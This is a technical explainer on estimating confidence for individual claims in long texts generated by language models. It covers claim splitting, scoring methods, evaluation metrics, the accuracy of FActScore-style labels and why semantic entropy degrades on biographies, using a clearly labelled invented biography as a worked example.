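# Claim-level uncertainty estimation for long-form text generated by language models

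## Putting a confidence on each statement in a long text

Claim-level uncertainty estimation is a family of methods that give each statement in a machine-written text its own score for how likely that statement is to be true. The methods work without a reference answer. An invented biography will serve as the example from here on:

> Mara Ellin was a Norwegian painter. She was born in Bergen in 1911, studied sculpture in Paris and won the national arts prize in 1952.

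The painter is invented, but language models often write passages like this, stating true and false claims in the same tone. The passage makes six atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be checked separately. A claim-level method gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidences below are also invented, as is the last column, which represents facts the method is not given.

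| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Ellin was Norwegian | 0.95 | yes |
| Mara Ellin was a painter | 0.90 | yes |
| Mara Ellin was born in Bergen | 0.85 | yes |
| Mara Ellin studied sculpture in Paris | 0.70 | no |
| Mara Ellin was born in 1911 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mara Ellin won the national arts prize in 1952 | 0.20 | no |

The whole passage could get a single score, such as the average of the six, which is 0.67. That fairly summarizes a text in which four of six claims are true, but it doesn't show a reader which two to distrust.

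### Splitting, scoring, combining

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage pipeline that fits most methods in this field.

In the first stage, decomposition, a language model rewrites the text as a list of claims that each make sense alone, replacing "she" with "Mara Ellin", for example. This model need not be the one that wrote the text. Decomposition seems to work well, though the evidence comes from a small sample. Two members of the team read 410 claims that Gemini-2.5-Flash had extracted from 15 texts. They found that one claim misreported its text, 13 made no sense without the surrounding context, and the model had missed three claims.

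Splitting the text into sentences instead of claims would take less computation, since a sentence in these experiments held about five claims. But one false claim makes the whole sentence false. Ellin's second sentence contains two false claims, so labeling the sentence false also labels her correct birthplace false. In biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash, 72% of the claims were true but only 46% of the sentences were, and the scores separated true from false less well for sentences than for claims.

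In the second stage, a scoring function uses evidence about the model's behaviour to assign each claim a confidence. If a yes-or-no answer is needed, every claim below a threshold is flagged, and choosing that threshold requires claims with known labels. For claims by Llama-4-Maverick, Bouchard and colleagues found that a threshold tuned on biographies worked nearly as well on texts about science and geography, but they advise retuning it whenever the scoring method changes.

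The third stage combines the claim scores into one score for the text, usually by averaging. Taking the minimum instead would give the Ellin passage 0.20. That may suit a setting where a single false claim would do serious harm, but in the 2026 experiments it lowered the text score's correlation with the true share of correct claims by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. Many applications skip this stage because they use the list of scored claims instead.

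With a threshold of 0.5, a program could flag Ellin's birth year and her prize for the reader. It could also delete them and have a language model rewrite the rest as a shorter biography. Three of the four remaining claims would be true, but the biography would lose a correct birth year and keep the false claim about Paris. On real biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash, Bouchard and colleagues deleted the least confident half of the claims and raised the share of true ones from 0.72 to about 0.90. They warn that the edited text also sounds more confident, because readers can't see what was removed. Instead of deleting the low-confidence claims, a program could hedge them ("Ellin may have won...") or, at greater expense, send them to a person or a search engine for checking. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to attach a confidence to each claim while it reasons, then uses those confidences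 to choose which claims stay in the answer.

### Where the scores come from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text y in reply to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

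The simplest way to compute confidence in a claim is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens that express it. For example, if the model wrote "1911" as "19", with probability 0.8, and then "11", with probability 0.5, the confidence is 0.40, as shown in the table.

Token probabilities take almost no extra compute, since the model calculates them anyway, but they mix several kinds of uncertainty. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, point out that a low probability may only reflect a choice between wordings that state the same fact, such as "won" and "received". Each token's probability also depends on all the text before it. Once the passage contains "sculpture", a later sentence about Ellin's bronzes becomes more probable, whether or not she ever worked in bronze.

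Sampling estimates the same uncertainty using only the generated text. If the program draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, repeated runs of the same prompt give different biographies. Details that the model has learned firmly should recur across them, and guesses should vary.

To compare the runs, a method needs some way to judge meaning, and the usual tool is an entailment model. This is a classifier that reads two texts and returns three probabilities: that the first supports the second, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. A basic claim confidence is the average probability of support over m sampled answers:

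confidence(claim) = (1/m) × Σ P(sampled answer j supports the claim)

For example, the claim might be that a person won a prize in 1952. Of five sampled biographies, one repeats the claim (probability of support 0.95), one dates the prize to 1956 (0.01), and three never mention a prize (0.02, 0.01 and 0.01). The average probability of support is 0.20.

Sampling can be used to score a single claim by comparing it with the whole of each sampled text and averaging the scores. Bouchard and colleagues found that this average matched or nearly matched every more elaborate scorer they tried, in all ten combinations of model and dataset. In 2024 Vashurin and colleagues had ruled out sampling for single claims, arguing that sampled texts drift apart and leave claims out, but this judgement has not held up because comparing a claim with whole texts removes the need to align them. The method requires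 several extra generations for every text.

Researchers can also ask the model directly whether a claim is true and read the probability of the token "True", or ask it for a numerical confidence. Other methods train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations during generation.

These methods need different degrees of access. Sampling and stated numbers need only the text, so they work with any commercial service. Probes need the model itself, so in practice they work only with models whose weights are public. Token probabilities fall in between, and commercial services provide them only for some models and settings. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users could still get the probability of each written token from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Requests for the runner-up tokens, which some methods need,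 often failed, and users also quoted an error message stating that token probabilities are not available for reasoning models. A post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that those two models return no token probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Both reports are based on users' tests, and the companies may have changed what they provide since.

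### Confidence is different from fact-checking

All of this evidence comes from the model's own behaviour, whereas a fact-checker looks the claim up. Vashurin and colleagues argue for using the model's behaviour partly because knowledge bases are incomplete. They tend to omit people like minor painters, while confidence scores are available for any claim.

These methods miss errors that a model makes consistently. If the training data repeated a false story about Ellin's years in Paris, most sampled biographies will repeat it too, and the claim will still score 0.70. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which all the sampled answers give the same wrong result. Agreement between samples measures how consistent the model's output is, which is only a proxy for truth. The two approaches can be combined by using confidence to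 choose which claims to look up.

Testing a confidence method also requires fact-checking, because researchers need to know which claims were true. They mostly get those labels from an automatic check against Wikipedia or web search, and this check makes errors too.

### Measuring whether the scores are any good

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random true claim scores above a random false one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The four true and two false claims in the Ellin passage form eight true-false pairs. The true claim scores higher in seven, so AUROC is 7/8, or about 0.88. In the eighth, the birth year (true, 0.40) scores below Paris (false, 0.70). Researchers normally pool claims from many texts before counting pairs, so a high AUROC may partly reflect differences between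 famous and obscure subjects and does not guarantee good ranking within one response.

AUROC can make a method look better than it is when false claims are rare. For example, if 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a threshold might flag 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 true claims. Catching 80% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10% looks strong, but only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, a precision of 30%. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the share of errors caught) as the threshold changes, and the area under it, AUPRC, falls when most flags are false alarms. Random guessing gives an AUPRC of about the share of the class being detected, here 0.05, compared with an AUROC of 0.5.

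For Ellin, ranking the claims from lowest score to highest gives a precision of 1/1 at the first false claim and 2/3 at the second. The average is 0.83, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

AUPRC depends heavily on whether a paper treats true or false claims as the class to detect. On biographies by GPT-4o, in which 79% of claims were true, the entailment scorer of Bouchard and colleagues reached an AUPRC of 0.90 but an AUROC of only 0.72. The AUPRC could be that high only because true claims were the target, so it is little evidence of how well the scorer finds false ones.

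The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well confidence scores identify which claims to delete. An evaluator removes the claims one at a time, least confident first, and records the share of true claims among those left. PRR compares the resulting curve with the curves for random deletion and for a perfect order that removes every false claim first.

| Claims deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
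|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By confidence | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Perfect order | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Random order | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

PRR = (method − random) / (perfect − random) = (0.87 − 0.67) / (0.91 − 0.67) ≈ 0.83

A PRR of 1 means the best possible order, and 0 means no better than chance. A negative value means the order is worse than chance, which Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales call "perverse" in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020). They used PRR on machine translation and speech recognition, where output quality varies by degree, which PRR can handle but AUROC cannot.

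Published PRR figures are hard to compare because they depend on where the curve stops. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops it once half the items have been rejected, since few applications could tolerate rejecting more. Stopping the Ellin curve after three deletions lowers the PRR from 0.83 to 0.69, even though the scores and facts are unchanged.

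AUROC, AUPRC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the claims with a confidence near 0.8 are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups claims into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Studies commonly use ten or more bins, but two are enough for six claims. The four claims with confidence above 0.5 average 0.85, and 75% of them are true, so the gap is 0.10. The two claims below 0.5 average 0.30, and half of them are true, so the gap is 0.20. ECE is therefore (4/6 × 0.10) + (2/6 × 0.20) ≈ 0.13, where 0 would be perfect.

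The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between each claim's confidence and its outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The Norwegian claim adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, while the Paris claim adds (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49, more than half the total. The average is 0.15, and lower is better. The score rises when confidences are badly calibrated and when they fail to separate true claims from false ones.

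### Good ranking with bad calibration

Dividing all six confidences by ten preserves their order, so every ranking measure stays the same, but the method now gives an absurdly low confidence of 0.095 to a claim that is plainly true. Giving every claim the same confidence of 0.67 produces the opposite failure, because the values are reasonable on average but don't rank the claims.

| Scores for the Ellin claims | AUROC | PRR | ECE | Brier |
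|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Divided by ten | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.67 for every claim | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

One scorer that Bouchard and colleagues tested links each claim to the sampled texts that support it and rates the claim by its PageRank, which is how often a random walk through the network lands on it. On biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash, it ranked claims almost as well as the entailment scorer (AUROC 0.77 versus 0.79) but was much worse calibrated (ECE 0.71 versus 0.12). Most of the difference in ECE arises because the landing frequencies must add up to 1 across the whole network. The network held roughly 85 claims and texts, so a typical claim scores about 0.01. Since 72% of the claims were true, the average score is too low by about 0.71.

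*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) reports the reverse pattern. On LongFact, a set of questions across 38 topics, Llama3-8B-Instruct's ratings of its own claims had an ECE of 0.035, better than the 0.085 of a score based on agreement between samples. But the self-ratings were worse at ranking true claims above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.77. On biographies, the ECE of the self-ratings rose to 0.27, against 0.10 for agreement, so good calibration on one kind of text is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

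Averaging can also hide the problem. The mean confidence of the Ellin claims is 0.67 and so is the share that is true, so the passage-level score is exactly right even though the claim-level scores are off by 0.13. In the same 2024 experiments, models generally looked better calibrated over whole responses than over single claims.

Which failure matters depends on how the scores are used. Deleting the weakest claims, or sending them to a checker, only requires scores that rank the claims well, but printing "80% likely" beside a sentence requires calibration. Much of the literature offers no evidence on calibration. Liang and colleagues count 146 papers that test uncertainty scores against correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking measures. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Vashurin and colleagues sort outputs of known quality into bins by raw score, then replace each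 score with the average quality of its bin. Given enough labelled claims of the same kind, this would correct the scores divided by ten, but it can't produce a ranking from a method that gives every claim 0.67.

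## FActScore: how claims are labelled true or false

Much of the work on claim confidence uses true and false labels produced by the procedure in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) or by one derived from it.

### From a biography to a score

Min and colleagues gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a person's name. Two were OpenAI models, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and the third was PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. The 183 people all had Wikipedia pages and were spread over five levels of fame and four world regions.

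InstructGPT split each sentence into atomic claims, and people corrected the lists, merging claims in 34% of cases and splitting them further in 18%. Experienced fact-checkers then compared each claim with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The irrelevant label covers claims about the wrong person and claims that depend on an earlier error. For example, one biography included the claim that Ylona Garcia appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. Wikipedia did not support this, so the next claim, that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show, was marked irrelevant.

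The score of a text y is a simple fraction:

FActScore(y) = supported claims in y / all claims in y

A model's score is the average over its biographies, excluding prompts it declined to answer. The Ellin passage would get 4/6, or 0.67, if Wikipedia matched the facts in the first table. In 2023, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure.

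"Supported" means that Wikipedia backs the claim, which is not quite the same as the claim being true. If Ellin's page left out her birthplace, the correct claim about Bergen would count as an error. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and searched the whole web. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention.

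Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version. It retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, puts them in a prompt with the claim and asks a language model "True or False?". The abstract reports an error rate below 2% for this version. That figure is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, using the best checker for that system. Claims wrongly labelled true and claims wrongly labelled false cancel out, so later work on confidence can easily misread the figure as the error rate on individual claims.

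A checker's errors can cancel in the overall score if it wrongly accepts about as many claims as it wrongly rejects. On ChatGPT's biographies, a checker built on a small LLaMA model estimated a score of 58.7%, almost exactly the human figure, but its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for finding unsupported claims was only 0.71. With ChatGPT as the checker, F1 rose to 0.80, but the estimated score was further off, at 65.1%, because most of its mistakes were labelling unsupported claims as supported. Tests of claim confidence use individual labels, so F1 is the relevant figure for them. The best checker reached an F1 of 0.88 on InstructGPT's biographies and 0.66 on PerplexityAI's.

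### What later benchmarks changed

Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are easy to check. In 2024 Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that covers more than biography, and SAFE, a checker that uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE adds two steps after splitting the text into claims. A language model rewrites vague references such as "he", then drops claims irrelevant to the question. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that the second step also removed claims worth checking, and that Wei and colleagues had evaluated SAFE only on FActScore's biographies.

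VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It skips advice, opinion and fiction. The extracting model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns. Three annotators compared its claim lists with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. Like SAFE, VeriScore uses a score that rewards both the number and the share of supported claims, so that a model can't do well by writing very little.

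VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive, so the label is weak evidence that a claim is false. When people judged 320 claims against the search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. About 94% of the unsupported claims in that sample were therefore ones that the search results didn't settle. An example is the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. Song and colleagues searched at length and found nothing for or against it. A confidence method tested on such labels is partly being tested on how well it predicts what search snippets mention. VeriScore is still in use, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) reports results from a version that runs on GPT-5.

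Bouchard and colleagues also checked claims against Wikipedia, but on topics other than biography. Their set has 400 prompts, 100 each on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves in the human body and mountains, and Gemini-2.5-Flash compares every claim with the relevant article. They chose the subjects with the longest articles, which should reduce the number of true claims that the articles don't support, but also leaves out obscure subjects, where models make more mistakes. Confidence scores did worse on this set than on biographies. Across five models from 2024 and 2025, the entailment scorer's AUROC was 0.67 to 0.72 on this set and 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies.

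### How splitting changes the labels

The checker receives only the claims that the splitter produces. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore's splitter produced "His notable film credits include *The Game*", which nobody can check without knowing who "his" refers to. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze point out in *DnDScore* (2024) that restoring the missing context works against splitting, because it adds other facts to a claim that was meant to contain only one. If "she was born in 1911" becomes "the Norwegian painter Mara Ellin was born in 1911", a mistake about her nationality could make a correct birth year count as false.

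Splitters also produce claims that overlap or are trivial. From one sentence about Longwood House, SAFE extracted separate claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums and one of the best in the world. Another of its claims was "3.2 is a number". Such claims can affect the results, as the Ellin passage shows. Suppose one splitter adds two trivial truths, such as "1911 is a year", each with a confidence of 0.99. Suppose another splits the statement about her prize into four overlapping claims (she won a prize, an arts prize, the national arts prize, the national arts prize in 1952), each with a confidence of 0.20. All four are false because she never won anything.

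| Splitter | True claims | FActScore | AUROC of the confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six claims | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Two trivial truths added | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Prize split into four | 4 of 9 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

AUROC rises both times because the extra claims are ones the method already ranked well. The text is the same in every row, and the method has no new information about Ellin.

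Subjective claims cause a different problem, since no evidence can settle them. Of the cases where two of FActScore's human annotators disagreed, 21% were subjective, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman "became an African American pioneer". Bouchard and colleagues use a language model to classify claims as objective or subjective, and test only on the objective ones.

Some claims can't be split without losing their point. Song and colleagues give the example that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship *solidified* his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether one led to the other. Claims like this are common in explanatory answers. In samples of 200, claims from answers to a layperson's questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's biographical claims,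 and the longer claims were more likely to be judged inconclusive.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested several splitting methods and found that FActScore's results depend on which one it uses. FActScore counts every unsupported claim against the model that wrote the text, even when the splitter introduced the error. A splitter can also err in the model's favour by altering a claim so that it is factual but no longer represents the original statement, a problem described in *DecMetrics* (2025). There is no standard splitting method, and *Core* (2024) notes that FActScore and other checkers each came with their own splitting prompt. AUROC figures from papers that use different splitters are therefore hard to compare, even when both papers used biographies and Wikipedia.

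### How often the labels are wrong

In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) checked FActScore's labels on 100 claims from biographies by Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023. Two people read the relevant Wikipedia article for each claim, and the claim counted as supported only if both said it was. FActScore matched their verdict 77.2% of the time, a modest result given that labelling every claim "supported" would have matched about 70% of the time.

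Labels based on web search have done somewhat better. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label names, dates and other spans. A human annotator agreed with 84% of its labels on 50 spans. The team also inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the spans without inserted errors.

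When errors are rare, many of the spans such a labeller flags are false alarms. At these rates, only 56% of its "false" labels would be correct in a dataset where 20% of the spans were false, compared with 84% in one where half were false.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), the most recent audit, found the same weakness in "false" labels. Two annotators judged claims against the retrieved evidence without seeing the automatic labels. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. For verdicts based on Wikipedia, they confirmed 76% of "supported" and 78% of "unsupported" labels. Because the annotators used the evidence that the system had retrieved, the audit tests how well the checker judged claims against that evidence, not how often the search missed better evidence.

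Manual review makes labels more accurate, but it is expensive. In FRANQ, a dataset of text written from retrieved sources, with separate labels for faithfulness and factuality, it raised label accuracy from 78% to 91%. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports a cost of about $7.50 per claim for labelling from scratch. At that price, the 3,617 Vicuna claims that Fadeeva and colleagues labelled automatically would have cost about $27,000. Two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims in the 2026 dataset, and all the label sets agreed on 94% of them, though the new annotators worked from the passage that the first group had chosen.

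Human labels are not a perfect standard either. FActScore's annotators agreed with each other on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system, and Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to debatable claims. One such claim was that Gerhard Fischer "is an inventor". The title of his Wikipedia page calls him one, but the metal detector, which he is known for, had existed for some forty years before his patent. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a search of human-labelled fact-checking benchmarks that flagged 344 of 1,749 examples as possibly ambiguous or mislabelled. Benchmarks in which every answer is known exactly, such as SALT, avoid this problem but do not use open-ended text.

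### What label errors do to AUROC

Suppose that 30% of the claims labelled false are really true and 5% of those labelled true are really false, which is close to what the 2026 audit found for VeriScore. Suppose also that a confidence method has a real AUROC of 0.85 and that the label errors are unrelated to its scores. The measured AUROC compares a random claim labelled true with a random claim labelled false, and in some of those pairs at least one label is wrong.

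| Claim labelled true is really | Claim labelled false is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 | 0.85 |
| true | true | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 | 0.50 |
| false | false | 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 | 0.50 |
| false | true | 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 | 0.15 |

Weighting each chance by its share of pairs gives a measured AUROC of about 0.73. With a for the share of "false" labels that are wrong and b for the share of "true" labels that are wrong, the general rule is:

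measured AUROC = 0.5 + (real AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

With these error rates, even a perfect method would score an AUROC of only 0.83, so a published AUROC in the 0.70s may come from a fairly good method. Given enough claims, the scores still rank methods correctly. A weaker method with a true AUROC of 0.75 would score 0.66 and still come second.

This no longer holds when the labels and the scores are wrong about the same claims. Suppose the checker, itself a language model, has also learned the false story about Ellin's studies in Paris and labels that claim true. The method from the first table gave the claim 0.70, while a better method gives it 0.10 and gives all other claims the same scores as the first method.

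| Confidence in the Paris claim | AUROC, correct labels | AUROC, Paris labelled true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

One wrong label has reversed the ranking, so the first method, which made the same mistake as the checker, now scores higher than the second, which did not. Collecting more claims would not help if the checker kept making the same kind of mistake.

Min and colleagues describe a biography that called Samuel Oboh Nigerian, while Wikipedia calls him a Canadian architect. A checker that had retrieved passages from his Wikipedia page still labelled the claim supported, which they attributed to a strong association between names and nationalities. A method that compared the claim with repeated answers sampled from the model made the same error. If that checker had supplied the labels, the sampling method's error would have been counted as correct.

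Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash as both a writer and the grader, so they had GPT-4o regrade 400 claims from each of four models. The two graders agreed on 91.8% of the claims written by Gemini-2.5-Flash and 92.0% of those written by GPT-4o, which gives no sign that Gemini favoured its own text. But this agreement can't rule out a shared bias, because two models that learned the same false information would also agree.

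Figures from Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that their data had this bias. Their best confidence method had an AUROC of 0.78 with human labels and 0.74 with FActScore's. If FActScore's verdicts are treated as yes-or-no answers, its reported accuracy and its own AUROC of 0.72 imply that about 37% of its "false" labels and 17% of its "true" ones were wrong. Unrelated errors at those rates would have lowered the method's AUROC from 0.78 to about 0.63. The actual drop was much smaller, which means that the labels and the scores tended to err together, although with a sample of 100 claims this could be chance. In all five mislabelled claims that the team printed, the confidence score agreed with FActScore rather than with the human annotators. For example, FActScore labelled "Van Gogh was a pastor" true, and the method gave it a confidence of 0.86. The same method ranked first under both sets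 of labels, so the bias did not change which method came out best, but it probably made every method look better than it would have with unrelated errors.

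## Semantic entropy on biographies: why short-answer methods degrade

Most uncertainty methods were designed for questions with answers of a few words, such as "In what year was Mara Ellin born?" These short-answer methods assume that the whole answer is either right or wrong, and they do noticeably worse on long text, even when applied to one claim at a time. Semantic entropy is a useful example because *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) tested it on short answers and then rebuilt it for biographies.

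### Entropy over meanings

A program asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness. The answers about Ellin's birth might include "1911", "She was born in 1911" and "1913". The program then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if an entailment model finds that each implies the other. It also gives the entailment model the question, because "1911" alone is not a full statement.

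Suppose six answers mean 1911, three mean 1913 and one means 1908. If p is the share of answers in a group, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if no two did, so higher entropy means lower confidence.

This version only counts answers, so it works without token probabilities. When these are available, Farquhar and colleagues weight each answer by its probability, but this made little difference to their results.

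Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so differences in wording don't affect the score. Entropy over exact word sequences counts "1911" and "She was born in 1911" as different outcomes, so it rises even though the answers agree. Across six chat models from 2023 and five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over word sequences and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The answers were single sentences of about 96 characters.

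The sorting step also sometimes makes mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The first answer doesn't entail the second, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

### What breaks on a whole biography

Suppose the program asks for ten biographies of Ellin instead of ten birth years. Two biographies have the same meaning only if each supports everything in the other. If one mentions her prize and the other mentions her parents instead, they belong in different groups even if both are true. Ten biographies will usually form ten groups, so the entropy will be near 2.30 whether the painter is famous or obscure.

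Two sampled biographies are unlikely to match on every claim, even when the model is fairly consistent, because they contain so many claims. If two texts agree on each claim with probability 0.9, independently of the others, they agree on all of six claims with probability 0.53. For 25 claims, about the number in the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues studied, the probability is 0.07.

In their 2026 experiments, they computed semantic entropy over whole biographies by five models. The resulting confidence still correlated with the share of true claims, at 0.31 to 0.47 depending on the model. Some of the sampled biographies must have landed in the same group, because the score would be constant if each had its own group, and a constant score can't correlate with anything. Averaging claim-level scores worked better, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.73 when an entailment model compared each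 claim with the sampled texts.

Sequence probability has a different problem, which is that it shrinks with every token because it is the product of the token probabilities. Ranking texts by it therefore largely means ranking them by length. If each token has a probability of 0.98, a five-token answer has a probability of about 0.90 and a 200-token biography has a probability of about 0.02.

The usual remedy is to average over tokens, as perplexity does by taking the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Both texts above then get the same score, because their geometric mean is 0.98. But averaging also hides errors. Changing one token's probability to 0.10 lowers the mean to 0.62 in the five-token answer but only to 0.97 in the biography.

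Averaging can also overcorrect for length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines to uncertainty against output length for translations, summaries and answers to maths problems. For German-to-English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty based on sequence probability rose steeply with length (a slope of 0.45 on normalized scales), while perplexity fell slightly (−0.08). On summaries, perplexity fell more steeply (−0.26). Summary quality rose only slightly with length, so perplexity made long summaries look more reliable than they were.

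The correction subtracts the uncertainty that the line predicts for the text's length. For summaries and maths, where quality varies with length, it also adds back a line fitted to quality, which requires some labelled examples. The correction raised the PRR of sequence probability by 0.09 to 0.18 on translations, depending on the quality measure, but by only 0.03 on summaries.

A score for a whole text can help a program choose which texts to send for checking, but even a well-corrected one can't locate an error. Bouchard and colleagues also tried BERTScore, which compares sampled texts word by word using a language model's numerical representations. On biographies by GPT-4o-mini, BERTScore correlated with the share of true claims at 0.67, almost the same as averaged claim scores at 0.68.

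### Scoring smaller pieces doesn't restore the accuracy

A whole text contains too much for one score, so researchers have tried the same methods on smaller pieces. Obeso and colleagues tested several scores on short trivia answers and on long answers by two models from 2024. They scored each name, date or other span separately, using the highest score among its tokens. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The semantic entropy in the table is a version adapted to long text.

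| Score and model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Long answers (LongFact) | Long medical answers (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Token entropy, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

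Every AUROC fell by at least 0.09 from trivia to LongFact and fell further on medical answers. This is partly because token entropy in free text also rises wherever several wordings or next topics would fit.

The results in the trivia column also differ from the 2024 result, with simple token entropy beating semantic entropy for both models. A likely reason is that Obeso and colleagues scored only the answer words, which removes most of the variation in wording that semantic entropy was designed to ignore.

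The size of the drop is uncertain because the two kinds of test differ in topic, difficulty and label quality as well as length. Trivia questions come with reference answers, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the long answers. If Claude made mistakes on LongFact at the same rates as in the earlier test with inserted errors, and those mistakes were unrelated to the method's scores, a method with a true AUROC of 0.94 would have a measured AUROC of at most 0.79. Labelling errors alone could then account for most of the fall to 0.74.

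However, under the same assumptions even a perfect method could score no higher than about 0.82. A linear probe scored 0.85 on those labels for Llama-3.1-8B, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Claude may have labelled real answers more accurately than the inserted errors suggest, or the probe may have learned Claude's mistakes, since its training labels came from the same procedure.

In another experiment, Obeso and colleagues varied only the training data, training linear probes on either trivia or long answers and testing both on the same long answers from LongFact. The probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 AUROC lower, and more trivia examples didn't close the gap. When the test answers were trivia, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower. This is stronger evidence of a real difference between short and long text, because both sets of probes were tested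 on the same questions and labels. The gap also matters in practice because trivia answers are much cheaper to label.

Token-based scores also did poorly with other labels. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) matched each claim to its tokens in the original text and had GPT-4o label the claims using Wikipedia. Averaged over five open models, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.62 on biographies and 0.55 on LongFact. The highest token entropy within each claim had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.54.

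### Thinner evidence on summaries and reports

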